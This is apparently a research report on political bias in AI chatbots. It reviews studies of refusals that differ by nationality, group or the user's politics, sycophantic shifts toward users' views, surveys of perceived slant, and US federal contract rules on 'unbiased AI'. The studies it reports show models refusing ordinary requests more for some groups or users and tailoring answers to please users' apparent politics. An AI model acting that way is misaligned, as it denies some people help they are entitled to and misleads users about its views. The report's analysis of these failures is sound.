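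*Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) found a larger gap in an older model. Llama 3.1 refused in 43 of 60 cases with a North Korean nationality and 20 of 60 with an American one, a gap of 38 percentage points. Google's Gemma 3 and a Mistral model did not refuse in any case with either nationality. The size of the gap is uncertain because there were only 60 answers for each nationality, and the researchers put the ratio of the two refusal rates between 1.5 and 3.3. They found the same pattern in a second set of prompts with different content.

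Minority status does not fully explain why the models protected some groups more than others in Khorramrouz and Levy's tests with hostile requests. Among religious groups, Taoists received the least protection, and atheists were in the bottom three along with Christians. The models may have learned to refuse hostile requests about groups that often appear in examples of hate speech, whatever the group's size. Replacing "Jews" with "Jewish people" made no significant difference, so the result does not depend on one sensitive word.

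These studies involve foreign countries and demographic groups, and there is less evidence about American politicians. Phan and colleagues tested five leading models on paired political requests that Anthropic had published for its own testing. GPT-5.5 refused 1% of requests, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 3%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 7%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 8% and Grok 4.3 10%. On the same requests, Grok scored 53% for even-handedness and the other four between 82% and 91%. Because Grok refused 10% of requests, at most a fifth of its pairs could have contained a refusal, so most of its unevenness must have come from differences in the answers it gave. However, the even-handedness score does not show which side fared worse.

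The same is true of Phan and colleagues' "Helpfulness Consistency" score. A judge model rates each answer separately as unhelpful, partly helpful or helpful, and the score is the average. A chatbot that helps one side fully and the other not at all would get 50%, as would a chatbot that gives both sides partial help. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 64% and GPT-5.5 scored 76%, so Claude was less forthcoming on these topics but not necessarily less fair.

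Two studies unexpectedly found more refusals about a Democrat than about Donald Trump. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) gave models text from Wikipedia between July and September 2025. GPT-4.1's refusals centred on American political figures, with the most for material about Joe Biden, followed by Trump and then Kamala Harris. The study counted refusals rather than comparing matched requests, so the ranking may partly reflect how much of the material concerned each person. In *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026), researchers asked models to estimate candidates' favourability during the 2024 election. Claude 3 Haiku refused for Harris but not for Trump, the reverse of what Alexa had done that September. The researchers suspected that precautions against election misinformation had caused the refusals, but that alone would not explain why the model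 refused for only one candidate.

### Refusals that depend on who is asking

A chatbot can also treat two people differently when they ask the same question. None of the incidents that officials cited were of this kind, perhaps because users can't see it. Timoneda points out that someone who gets no answer can't know that another user got one.

Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, gave models short biographies of a user, followed by questions from national election surveys in the United States, Britain and Australia. The 2,700 biographies covered every combination of ideology, race, gender, age and education that the researchers had chosen. Each conservative user therefore had a liberal twin who differed in nothing else. Most of the open-weight models refused less than 1% of the time. In three models the user's ideology made a clear difference to the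 refusal rate on the first attempt:

| Model | Conservative user | Neutral user | Liberal user | Gap, conservative minus liberal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.6% | 33.3% | 21.2% | 13.4 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 13.5% | 7.0% | 3.1% | 10.4 points |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 25.5% | 11.9% | 16.2% | 9.3 points |

All three models refused conservatives more often than liberals, but the refusal rates for neutral users suggest different reasons. Llama 3.1 8B refused neutral users almost as often as conservatives, so the gap came mostly from refusing liberals less. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused neutral users least, and mentioning either ideology made refusals more likely, with a larger increase for conservatism. In both Llama models, the gap between conservatives and liberals appeared within every topic, so it was not produced by a few sensitive subjects.

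The other closed models had no such gap on the first attempt. GPT-6 Luna refused 2.4% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 5.4%, and neither rate varied by more than 5 points with any feature of the user. But Gemini often wrote an overview of the issue without giving the rating that the question asked for. After the researchers repeated the failed questions, Gemini still gave no usable rating to 47% of conservative users and 37% of liberal ones. This 10-point gap is as large as Llama 4 Scout's, but it appears only if non-committal answers count as refusals.

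Timoneda does count such answers as refusals. He registered his plan in advance and held 7,500 conversations with six chatbots. A scripted user revealed a political view over several turns of small talk, asked a question such as whether abortion should be legal, and then pressed twice for a direct answer. GPT-5.5 declined to take a position on abortion in 7% of its answers, while the other five chatbots declined in 76% to 100% of theirs. Two of the tested models also labelled the answers, and their labels agreed 94% of the time. The main results hold with either model's labels alone.

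The models differed in which side they refused more. GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Mistral Small 3.2 declined more often for conservatives. Timoneda's fitted trend implies a difference between strong liberals and strong conservatives of about 12 points for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek, and 24 points for Mistral. Grok 4.3 declined equally often for liberals and conservatives, and Gemma 4 declined every time. Claude Opus 4.8 declined less often for strong conservatives, giving them a position in 35% of its answers, compared with 3% for everyone else.

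Counting refusals alone would make Grok look fair and Claude look biased towards conservatives, which is misleading about both. Some of the positions Claude gave to strong conservatives were liberal, so it was not simply telling them what they wanted to hear. Grok answered few people on either side, but the answers it gave to strong conservatives were almost completely opposed to legal abortion.

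Anthropic made both Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Haiku 5.5, yet one refused conservatives less and the other refused them more. Besides being different models, they were tested differently. Haiku read a one-line description and had to choose a rating, whereas Opus had a long conversation with someone who had explained their view of abortion. The results do not support a general claim about how Claude treats conservatives.

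### Audits partly measure who the model thinks is asking

Before these tests, the best-known evidence of political bias came from giving models political questionnaires. Researchers scored a model's answers and usually placed it on the left. This approach assumes that a model has a fixed position, but models also tend to agree with the user's apparent views. Post-training can reinforce this tendency, called sycophancy, because human raters like agreeable answers.

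Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, tested how much this habit affects answers to the questionnaires. They gave three well-known questionnaires to six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and collected 30,990 answers. They sometimes added a sentence in which the user claimed a political identity. For their main measure, they used the 500 survey questions that most divide Americans by party and recorded whether a model's answers were closer to those of Democrats or Republicans.

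When the user stated no political identity, the six models' answers were closer to Democrats' on 70–77% of the questions. When the user claimed to be a progressive Democrat, the share rose to 85–93%. When the user claimed to be a conservative Republican, it fell to 14–43%, so every model was closer to Republicans on most questions. On a finer measure of distance between answers, the models' answers shifted about eight times as far for the conservative as for the progressive.

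Törnberg and Schimmel think the models may have already been adapting to a left-leaning questioner when nobody had said who was asking. When asked which answer an unidentified questioner wanted to hear, the models chose the Democratic answer 75% of the time. When asked to describe the likely questioner, they mentioned a researcher, a pollster or an academic in 94% of replies. Telling the models that the questioner was a university researcher barely changed their answers, as one would expect if they were already answering as though to a researcher.

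This weakens earlier claims of a left lean without refuting them. The models did give left-leaning answers on all three questionnaires, and a user who never mentions politics might get similar ones. But the scores measure how a model responds to what looks like a survey, so they are poor evidence of what it tells a conservative after a long conversation, or of a fixed ideology that developers have put into the product.

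The size of the effect is also open to doubt. The added sentence began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", which a model could take as an instruction to answer like a conservative Republican. The models also had less room to move left than right, since they started at 70–77%. The models that started furthest left moved furthest right (a correlation of 0.80), which Törnberg and Schimmel see as further support for their theory. This is weak evidence, because there were only six models and those that started further left had more room to move right. Törnberg and Schimmel acknowledge that a model's statement about what a questioner wants may not describe how it arrived at its answer.

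Later work confirms that chatbots shift towards the user's politics, but it does not confirm the eightfold imbalance. In Timoneda's conversations, all the chatbots that took positions on abortion shifted towards the user, even though the user never named a party or asked the model to adopt a role. On a scale where 10 means legal in all cases, GPT-5.5 averaged 6.8 with a user who had revealed nothing, 8.4 with strong liberals and 4.8 with strong conservatives, so it moved about as far in one direction as in the other. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found that every model with enough usable answers shifted towards the ideology in the user's biography. When they instead varied the wording of the question without describing the user, liberal wording moved the answers by 0.74 points on a five-point scale and conservative wording by 0.23, the opposite imbalance to the one Törnberg and Schimmel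 found.

Chatbots' accommodation of users' apparent politics also complicates tests of refusal. A request for a poem praising Trump suggests that the user likes Trump, so replacing Trump with Biden changes both the subject and the user's apparent politics. The chatbot could be reacting to either. A tester could separate the two by having declared Republicans and declared Democrats each ask for both poems.

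### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement between tests comes from how they define a refusal. Claude models refused 3% of political requests in one test and declined to take a position on abortion in 92% of answers in another. Both figures can be right, because a chatbot that will write an argument for either side may still decline to take a side itself. The lower figure is more relevant to a complaint that a chatbot would not write a speech.

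The way researchers score refusals can hide a chatbot's political bias. Some score a refusal as the midpoint of the scale. Timoneda shows that this makes Grok look centrist on abortion, although the answers it did give were conservative on average. Others drop refusals, which hides any difference in how often a chatbot refuses each side.

Wording matters about as much as the choice of model. In tests by Phan and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7's helpfulness score was 39% when prompts began "Tell me how" and 90% when prompts on the same topics began "Argue that". Its overall score ranged from 45% to 64% depending on the judge. *No for Some, Yes for Others* found that several older models refused more when the prompt did not insist on an answer. Without that insistence, Llama 2 13B refused 74% of the time when asked to judge whether a text was offensive. Two studies of the same model can therefore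 report very different refusal rates because one pushes harder for an answer.

Models also differ in which topics they avoid. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 72% of questions about abortion but fewer than 5% of those about Gaza or Ukraine. Llama 3.1 8B refused most often on Gaza. In Timoneda's test, DeepSeek took few positions on abortion but answered readily on Catalan independence, while Claude Opus 4.8 declined on Catalonia for nearly everyone and no longer treated users differently. A test on a single issue can therefore find a bias that would not appear on another.

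Results also go out of date quickly. Phan and colleagues gave GPT-5 a helpfulness score of 87%, GPT-5.2 a score of 51% and GPT-5.5 a score of 76%. Timoneda found that Grok 3 accommodated both liberals and conservatives on abortion, while Grok 4.3 accommodated only conservatives. Khorramrouz and Levy measured selective refusals in models that companies have since replaced, so their results are better evidence that chatbots can refuse selectively than that current ones do.

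Studies have found a left lean more consistently than any pattern in refusals, but the lean depends on what counts as the middle. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) had 7,434 people rate answers and found that every model except Grok leaned liberal by default, though the lean varied by issue. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) tested six chatbots on Sweden's 2026 election and found that only Grok was tied between the Social Democrats and the conservative Moderates. A similar American test had put every model closer to the Democrats. The researchers suggest that the difference is partly due to national context, since Sweden is generally further left than the United States on matters such as tax and welfare.

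Even a well-measured refusal gap doesn't show why the chatbot refused. Yadav and colleagues tried to separate safety from political censorship with 3,600 sensitive prompts, based partly on posts that Twitter had removed or withheld. They reduced each prompt to its topics and asked the model only whether it could answer questions about them. A model that refuses the original prompt may be avoiding harm, but one that refuses the bland version seems to be avoiding the subject itself. Most of the seven models refused at least some of the bland versions. The method can still misclassify refusals as political censorship, because a model that merely reacts to alarming words would also refuse both versions.

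## Surveys and experiments on who sees bias

Users can miss a refusal gap that a paired-prompt test finds or believe in a bias that no test has found, and political pressure depends mostly on what people believe. On average, Americans who read chatbots' answers to contested political questions think the answers lean left, and Democrats often agree with Republicans about this. There is much less evidence that perceiving bias makes people want the government to act.

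### How Americans rated real answers

In May 2025 Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford University released a study of perceived slant in chatbots' answers. They asked 24 models from eight companies 30 political questions on subjects such as the death penalty, school vouchers, gun control and tariffs. They then showed the answers to 10,007 Americans without naming the models. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 ratings in total. Readers compared two answers at a time. According to Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*, they judged which was more biased, or whether both or neither were, and then in which direction.

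Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reported that readers thought nearly all the models leaned left on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a slant in the models of all eight companies, while Democrats saw a milder slant in the models of seven. Readers rated OpenAI's models the most slanted, about four times as slanted as Google's. Those of Musk's xAI, which advertises its lack of bias, ranked second.

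Perceived slant varied widely between models. On a scale where zero means no slant and negative numbers lean Democratic, OpenAI's o3 averaged −0.17, and readers saw a Democratic slant on 27 topics and no slant on the other three. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged −0.02, and readers saw a Democratic slant on six topics, a Republican slant on three and no slant on 21. Google's and DeepSeek's models were on average statistically indistinguishable from neutral, although Fox Business reported that all major models had a left-wing bias.

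The researchers also told the models to take a neutral stance. Readers then saw less slant, trusted the answers more and were more willing to use the model. The instruction reduced perceived slant most among Republicans, although their interest in using the models rose only modestly. On the death penalty, for example, one of Alibaba's models had argued for abolition without mentioning victims' families or deterrence. Under the neutral instruction, a Google model gave strong arguments for both sides and noted that the states disagree.

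Models were poor at predicting how slanted people would find an answer. Many of the controlled tests, including OpenAI's own, use a model to grade answers, so their scores may not match what users perceive.

The three researchers repeated the study on models released by late summer 2025. According to Hall's *AI’s Political Architecture*, Grok looked the furthest left in the new ratings, and only Gemini did not look noticeably left-leaning. By contrast, *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* found in 2026 that Grok was the only model that did not lean liberal. Either xAI had changed Grok in the meantime or the choice of questions made the difference.

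### Why a slanted answer is not a refusal

These ratings measure how slanted an answer looks, so they reveal little about whether a chatbot refuses one side's requests more than the other's. Readers compared different models' answers to the same question, but did not see how a single model handled matched requests from opposite sides. The questions also did not presuppose a political lean. A chatbot that wrote poems only for Biden could therefore have looked neutral in this study. Opposing the death penalty could have made a chatbot look left-leaning even if it wrote poems for everyone.

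Rewarding neutral-looking answers could make chatbots less helpful. Hall recalls that in February 2024 Gemini would not say whether Hitler or Elon Musk's memes had harmed society more. The study mostly avoided this problem by asking about values, on which people can disagree even when they agree on the facts. Hall told Harrison that users might see a factually wrong answer as neutral and a plain statement of facts as biased. His team planned to test that next.

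The readers also saw answers written for no particular user, whereas chatbots adapt to real users' apparent politics. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, told ChatGPT a user's views on guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination without naming a party, then asked it eight questions on other subjects in new chats. ChatGPT mentioned "economy" and "local" more often to users with Republican views, and "democracy" and "global" more often to those with Democratic views. Its answers to a user with no stated views most resembled those it gave to a user with Democratic views. The study was small and tested only GPT-4o, but it suggests that the adaptation carries over into new conversations on other subjects.

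### Whether partisans would call any answer biased

Partisans tend to see balanced coverage as biased against their own side, which psychologists call the hostile media effect. In the original study (Vallone, Ross and Lepper, 1985), pro-Israeli and pro-Arab students watched the same television reports about a massacre in Beirut, and each group thought the reports favoured the other side. If people react to chatbots in this way, complaints of bias will continue however balanced the chatbots' answers become.

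The ratings of chatbot answers fit this theory only in part. Democrats usually saw a left-wing slant in the answers that Republicans thought left-wing, whereas a strong hostile media effect would have led them to see a right-wing one. In the later ratings, Democrats saw a left-wing slant in three of the five models that Hall compared by party. Republicans perceived more slant, as the theory predicts, but the two parties mostly disagreed about its size, not its direction. Republicans also noticed when a model became more neutral, which they would not have done if they saw hostility in everything a chatbot wrote. The test is imperfect because many of the answers were not balanced.

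Readers of each party thought more highly of answers slanted their way than other readers did. But Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave the highest quality ratings to answers without a slant. Some readers may have called an answer unslanted because they agreed with it.

People are more partisan when they choose a chatbot for themselves. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent* (2026) involved fact-checking bots designed to lean left or right, and most participants correctly perceived which way a bot leaned. Among liberals, 88.8% chose the left-leaning bot, as did 75.4% of moderates, while 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. Conservatives were therefore less likely than liberals to choose a bot on their own side, which is surprising if they are the group most worried about bias.

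*Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) tested the hostile media effect on news that language models had edited to remove partisan bias. The editing made readers from the opposing political side more receptive, but by less than the models had predicted. Readers may react differently to a chatbot, which has no byline or masthead to indicate its political leaning.

### What pollsters have asked

Poll questions often combine political bias with other complaints. In a poll of 2,585 people on 1–4 June 2026, reported in The Center Square's *Poll* (2026), 57% of voters trusted AI "not very much" or "not at all" to provide accurate and unbiased information about politics and current events. People who worry about invented facts and people who worry about left-wing answers would give the same response, so the result doesn't measure how many people think chatbots are politically biased.

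*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports a survey, run from December 2025 to January 2026, that asked people to choose among five descriptions of ChatGPT, from "a strong left-wing bias" through "relatively neutral" to "a strong right-wing bias". Most people who had read nothing about the subject beforehand had no strong opinion. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their party. The respondents came from an online panel with quotas for party, age and sex, and they had just talked to ChatGPT about economics, so the results only roughly represent the country as a whole.

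Verasight's *Views on AI in elections*, a March 2026 survey of 1,000 adults, found that 59% of Republicans were uncomfortable using a chatbot to help decide how to vote, compared with 63% of Democrats and 67% of independents. If bias against conservatives were the main reason for distrusting chatbots, Republicans should be the most reluctant to take political advice from them.

Regular users seem fairly content with chatbots. In *Close encounters of the AI kind*, Rainie (2025) surveyed a representative sample of 500 American users in January 2025 and found that 59% were satisfied with the fairness of the models they used and 18% were not. The Media Research Center (2026), the conservative group behind the ranking of presidents that Missouri cited, complained that users fail to notice bias. It relied on another organisation's interviews with just over 50 regular users in the United States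 and India, who generally trusted chatbots and distrusted the news media. That sample is too small to support the group's headline claim about a majority of users.

Users can be satisfied with chatbots and still judge their political answers left-leaning when researchers show them a set. Many people rarely see such answers outside these studies. In August 2025 the Pew Research Center found that 9% of American adults got news from chatbots often or sometimes, and 75% never did. Hall puts the share who ask ChatGPT about politics at about one in five.

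### Whether perceived bias reduces trust

No experiment seems to have shown people a double standard in what chatbots refuse and then measured their trust in chatbots or their support for regulation. The closest is an experiment by DiGiuseppe and Robison that used warnings about political bias. They recruited 2,144 Americans who believed at least one of six claims that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves affordable housing. They then instructed ChatGPT to persuade each person of the economists' view in a three-round conversation, without making up evidence.

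The researchers randomly divided people into four groups before the conversation. One group saw nothing, another read that AI systems in general may be biased, and a third read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. The last group read the same warning as the third, along with facts and a photograph linking Sam Altman to that party. Republicans in this group learned that he had donated $200,000 to help re-elect Biden, and Democrats learned that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund.

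| What people read beforehand | Average move towards the economists' view, on a 0–4 scale | Loss of persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.20 points | – |
| Training data favour the other party | 0.93 points | 23% |
| The same, with Altman's political links | 0.86 points | 28% |

The general warning made almost no difference, so people reacted to the idea that ChatGPT was biased against their side, not to the possibility of bias in general. With the strongest warning, the share of people who completely reversed their view fell from 34.4% to 22.1%. People who saw that warning also wrote more and argued more.

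The effect on trust was smaller. The strongest warning reduced general trust in AI chatbots by 0.10 standard deviations, so about 54% of people who read nothing trusted chatbots more than the average person who read the warning. Participants' willingness to have AI challenge their opinions again fell by 0.20 standard deviations, and support for politicians using AI to research policy fell by 0.24. These reactions were measured minutes after participants read one short text. Hearing the same accusation for months could have a larger effect, or people could get used to it.

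The experiment also supports the second link in the argument, that publicity leads people to perceive bias. Both partisan warnings made people more likely to think ChatGPT was biased against their party, and the gap between Republicans and Democrats became statistically insignificant. ChatGPT's instructions were the same in every group, so the accusation was enough to create the perception. A video like the one of Alexa praising Harris might be more convincing because it shows the bias happening, or less convincing because it shows only one answer.

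People who notice a bias for themselves may react differently. In the 2024 study *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Democrats and Republicans discussed political topics with biased chatbots before making decisions. Participants who recognised the bias were no less susceptible to it. But recognition was not randomly assigned, so this is weaker evidence about the effect of awareness than a comparison of randomly assigned warnings.

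### Support for regulation and other worries about AI

When Rainie asked users who should be mainly responsible for limiting bias in models' answers, 49% chose the models' creators, 12% chose government and 12% chose users themselves. Republicans and Democrats did not differ. More users wanted government to take charge of assessing environmental effects (33%), protecting privacy (26%) and addressing inequities (24%). The question did not specify political bias, so some people may have had racial or gender bias in mind. The survey came six months before Trump's order on "woke" AI.

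A different question produced a very different result. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a May 2025 survey by Rasmussen Reports with the Heartland Institute, a free-market advocacy group, 77% of 1,067 likely voters supported a law requiring developers to make AI protect constitutional rights such as freedom of speech and religious expression. But few people would want to oppose free speech in the abstract, and the question mentioned neither political bias nor any cost. It also began with the statement that AI's growing role "raises serious concerns about how AI might treat people".

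General polls on AI regulation give little sign that the party that sees more bias also wants more regulation. Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* covers an AI Policy Institute poll on whether government should review the most advanced models before their release. Tech Brew (2025) reports Pew's figures on trust in the federal government to regulate AI, and Axios' *GOP embraces AI over Dems* (2026) covers changing opinions of AI.

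| Question | Republicans | Democrats | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support a law making AI protect rights such as free speech | 80% | 77% | Rasmussen Reports |
| Support a government review before release | 64% | 76% | Star-Telegram |
| Trust the US government to regulate AI effectively | 54% | 36% | Tech Brew |
| Have a more positive opinion of AI than a year ago | 44% | 35% | Axios |

Republicans perceive more political slant in chatbots than Democrats do, but they are warming to AI faster and are less supportive of reviews before release. They also trust the government more to regulate AI, which probably has more to do with Trump's return to office than with chatbots. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) describes Democrats' greater doubts about government as a recent change. Even so, Republicans who see bias may want regulation more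 than Republicans who don't. Comparing parties can't show whether this is true, so a survey would have to ask the same people about both bias and regulation.

The public seems to worry more about other problems with AI than about bias. In Rainie's survey, 59% of users expected language models to cause significant job losses within ten years, about three times the share who were dissatisfied with the models' fairness, although the questions are too different to compare strictly. His question about responsibility did not cover jobs or children's safety. Axios attributes Americans' unease about AI to predictions of job losses, data centres, energy costs, misuse and government overreach, a list that does not include political bias. The Pew Research Center (2026) found that majorities thought AI was advancing too quickly and would put their personal information at risk.

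Officials can still act on political bias without broad public demand, since a small group of committed supporters or a television segment may be enough. Grimmer did not think his results justified a law, though critics of "woke" AI could easily cite them. He told Fox Business that it was "way too early" to decide what an overarching regulation would look like, and that such regulation could stifle a young industry. He and his colleagues hoped instead that companies would use readers' ratings to adjust their models.

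## Federal orders and contract rules

One of the three examples in Executive Order 14319 is a one-sided refusal, but the contract rules that followed deal mostly with neutral content and paperwork. Between December 2025 and October 2026, the White House budget office, the Energy Department, the Pentagon and the General Services Administration (GSA), which sets up contracts that other agencies buy through, each turned the order into instructions or contract terms. GSA went furthest on refusals, proposing to ban them outright, but it withdrew the proposal about three months later.

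### What the order requires

Trump signed the order on 23 July 2025. It directs agency heads to buy only large language models developed according to two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate answers "in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs unless those judgments are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end ...".

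That exception lets a model express an opinion that the user prompted, such as in a speech in favour of diversity programmes. It also lets a developer build a judgement into a model if users can easily find out about it, and the order requires the budget office to let vendors meet this condition by disclosing system prompts, specifications or evaluations. This part of the principle is therefore closer to a disclosure rule than to a ban. A vendor that published a partisan system prompt could comply with it, but would still have trouble calling the product a neutral tool.

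The principle also treats unintended slant inconsistently. It requires models to be neutral, whatever the cause of a slant, but forbids developers from encoding judgements only if they do so intentionally. People at OpenAI said that nobody had meant ChatGPT to refuse the Trump poem. If they were right, the refusal would not have broken the ban on encoding judgements, but it might have broken the requirement of neutrality. Neither principle mentions refusals, so vendors have to guess whether a refusal like this one would be a violation.

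DEI is the only "dogma" that the order names. The words "such as" make it an example, so a model whose answers were manipulated in favour of a conservative doctrine would also break the rule. But a vendor deciding which biases to look for first can find only one in the order.

The order applies only to federal purchases and states that the government "should be hesitant to regulate" AI models in the private market. Companies that sell nothing to the government have no duty under it, and a company that does sell to the government could offer agencies a separately configured version of its chatbot. The order creates no enforceable rights, so a user who meets a one-sided refusal cannot rely on it to sue the government.

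New contracts must let an agency charge the vendor for the cost of taking a model out of service if the agency ends the contract because the vendor broke its terms and did not fix the problem within a reasonable time. Trump gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, 120 days to write guidance that would allow for technical limits and avoid "over-prescription".

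### What vendors must disclose

OMB's director, Russell Vought, issued the guidance on 11 December 2025, three weeks late. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), usually known as M-26-04, repeats both principles but omits the words "such as DEI" and the incidents mentioned in the order. It covers every large language model that an agency buys, except those in national security systems, for which Vought only encouraged agencies to follow it. It also exempts free open-source models and AI that contractors use incidentally.

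Agencies must ask every vendor for four things:

- an acceptable use policy, which sets out what customers may and may not do with the model
- a model, system or data card, which often summarises the training process, known risks and test scores
- tutorials or other guidance for users
- a way for users to tell the vendor about outputs that violate the principles.

None of these is a test of political neutrality. A card may include bias scores, but M-26-04 does not require any particular score. A vendor can therefore meet the minimum without comparing how its model handles Republican and Democratic requests.

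An agency can ask for more if it thinks the planned use calls for it, for example if the public will use the chatbot. This "enhanced" disclosure can include system prompts, the training steps that affect factual accuracy, changes made to comply with foreign regulations, and the methods and results of the vendor's bias tests. Vought gave "testing prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics" as an example of such a test. He did not say how many pairs to use, how to grade the answers or how large a gap is acceptable.

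Those omissions leave vendors a lot of discretion. Two vendors could both report good results after measuring different things, because small tests measure refusal gaps imprecisely and scores depend partly on which model grades the answers. Agencies can also ask what types of output a vendor's filters restrict. An agency would learn from the answer which subjects a model avoids, but not whether it avoids them equally for both sides.

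Setting a pass mark has drawbacks, because tests of political bias go out of date within months and a single threshold would suit some uses badly. Vought noted that neutrality will probably matter less than truthfulness in a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, described the guidance as "relatively limited" because it bars no particular model and only requires vendors to provide information.

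The weakness of this approach is that vendors assess themselves. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, pointed out that an earlier OMB memo on buying AI required independent evaluation, which M-26-04 does not mention. Vought wrote that M-26-04 complements the earlier memo, so the requirement may still apply. Hickok also objected that users' complaints go to the vendor, which has a conflict of interest. M-26-04 partly addresses this by requiring agencies to set up their own process for staff to report violations, but members of the public who use an agency's chatbot may still be able to complain only to the vendor.

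Agencies should make the disclosure requirements "material to eligibility and payment", so that they can terminate a contract for default if the vendor refuses to correct a violation the agency has identified. A biased answer alone does not end a contract. Agencies had to include terms on the principles in new solicitations immediately, and had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. They need to change existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", and at the latest before extending them. The guidance expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB decides otherwise, but the order has no expiry date.

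### The Energy Department's version

Two months after the March deadline, the Energy Department told its contracting officers to put a standard clause into contracts where AI is a predominant part of the purchase. The department's letter of 8 May, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), contains the full clause. The clause defines neutrality more precisely than the order does, stating that an AI system must not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" in its default behaviour.

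This definition fits uneven refusals better than the order's wording does, because it covers treating one side worse as well as promoting the other, and it does not depend on the developer's intent. The word "systematically" also means that one screenshot would not be enough to prove a violation. A model that often declined to explain Republican policies but readily explained Democratic ones would clearly break the rule.

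The Trump poem is a harder case. The clause requires neutral answers "absent a user's explicit request for a particular perspective", and asking for an admiring poem is such a request. A contractor could argue that the rule doesn't cover refusing the poem, because the refusal isn't default behaviour. The department could reply that the choice of which partisan requests a model fulfils is itself a default. The clause doesn't settle this, although partisan requests caused most of the complaints about refusals.

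Contractors must run documented tests for ideological, demographic and viewpoint bias, including prompt-pair tests "where feasible", and give the department a summary if it asks. They must also recheck the system's compliance every year unless the department sets a different interval. The letter requires solicitations to state minimum thresholds for accuracy and performance but gives no figure for neutrality. The clause also leaves unclear who writes the tests, since it refers to "Contractor provided, government approved Government-defined test suites".

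Enforcement would begin with a written notice and time for the contractor to fix the problem at its own expense. If the contractor didn't fix it, the department could withhold payment, suspend some of the AI's functions, record the failure in the contractor's performance evaluations or end the contract. For now, the clause does not apply to management and operating contracts, under which companies and universities run most of the department's national laboratories. According to the letter, these contracts are exempt because the policy is difficult to apply to research, and further guidance will follow.

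### GSA's ban on refusals

GSA's first draft of the clause, released on 6 March 2026, went much further. It was written for GSA's Multiple Award Schedule, a set of long-term contracts that many agencies buy through. *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) states that an AI system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". This requirement appears in a licence allowing the government to use the system for "any lawful Government purpose", separate from the rules on neutrality.

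The ban applied even to refusals that favoured neither side. A vendor that declined to argue for any presidential candidate, as Amazon did after the Alexa video, would have broken GSA's rule. M-26-04 had treated acceptable use policies as routine documents for vendors to hand over, but GSA's draft would have overridden any part of a policy that conflicted with the clause.

The wording probably comes more from a dispute about military uses of AI than from complaints about political refusals. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* reports that the government had recently ordered all agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company fell out with the Pentagon. The Pentagon had reportedly demanded permission to use Anthropic's model for "all lawful purposes", a phrase very close to the one in GSA's licence. The similarity suggests a link but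 does not prove that the dispute led to the clause.

The ban was also narrower than it looked, because GSA added that vendors did not have to retrain a model or change its weights, the numbers set during training. A vendor would have had to remove filters and change system prompts, but could have kept any refusals the model learned in post-training. OpenAI had no rule against praising Trump, so the ban might not have covered ChatGPT's refusal to write the poem.

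A separate part of the draft required vendors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that their systems followed the Unbiased AI Principles. GSA restored the reference to DEI that Vought had dropped, and left out the order's exception for judgements that users prompt or can readily see. It also applied the principles to all AI systems, not just language models. The government could run its own tests at any time for bias, "unsolicited ideological content" and other factors of its choosing, without revealing its questions or methods. Secrecy makes it harder for vendors to train a model to pass, but a vendor that failed a secret test of an undefined quality would have had little basis for a challenge.

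The simplest way for a vendor to remove uneven refusals is to refuse both sides. Under the March draft, doing so would have satisfied the neutrality rule but broken the ban on refusals.

Civil rights groups asked GSA to change both parts. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Response to GSA Draft AI Procurement Clause* (2026), which the American Civil Liberties Union and four other organisations signed, argued that the ban confused responsible safeguards with arbitrary refusals. The government could have insisted on using a model for a task even if the developer's own tests had shown that it gave biased or inaccurate results there. The groups wanted GSA to state that a system must refuse when an answer would violate civil rights law or the Constitution.

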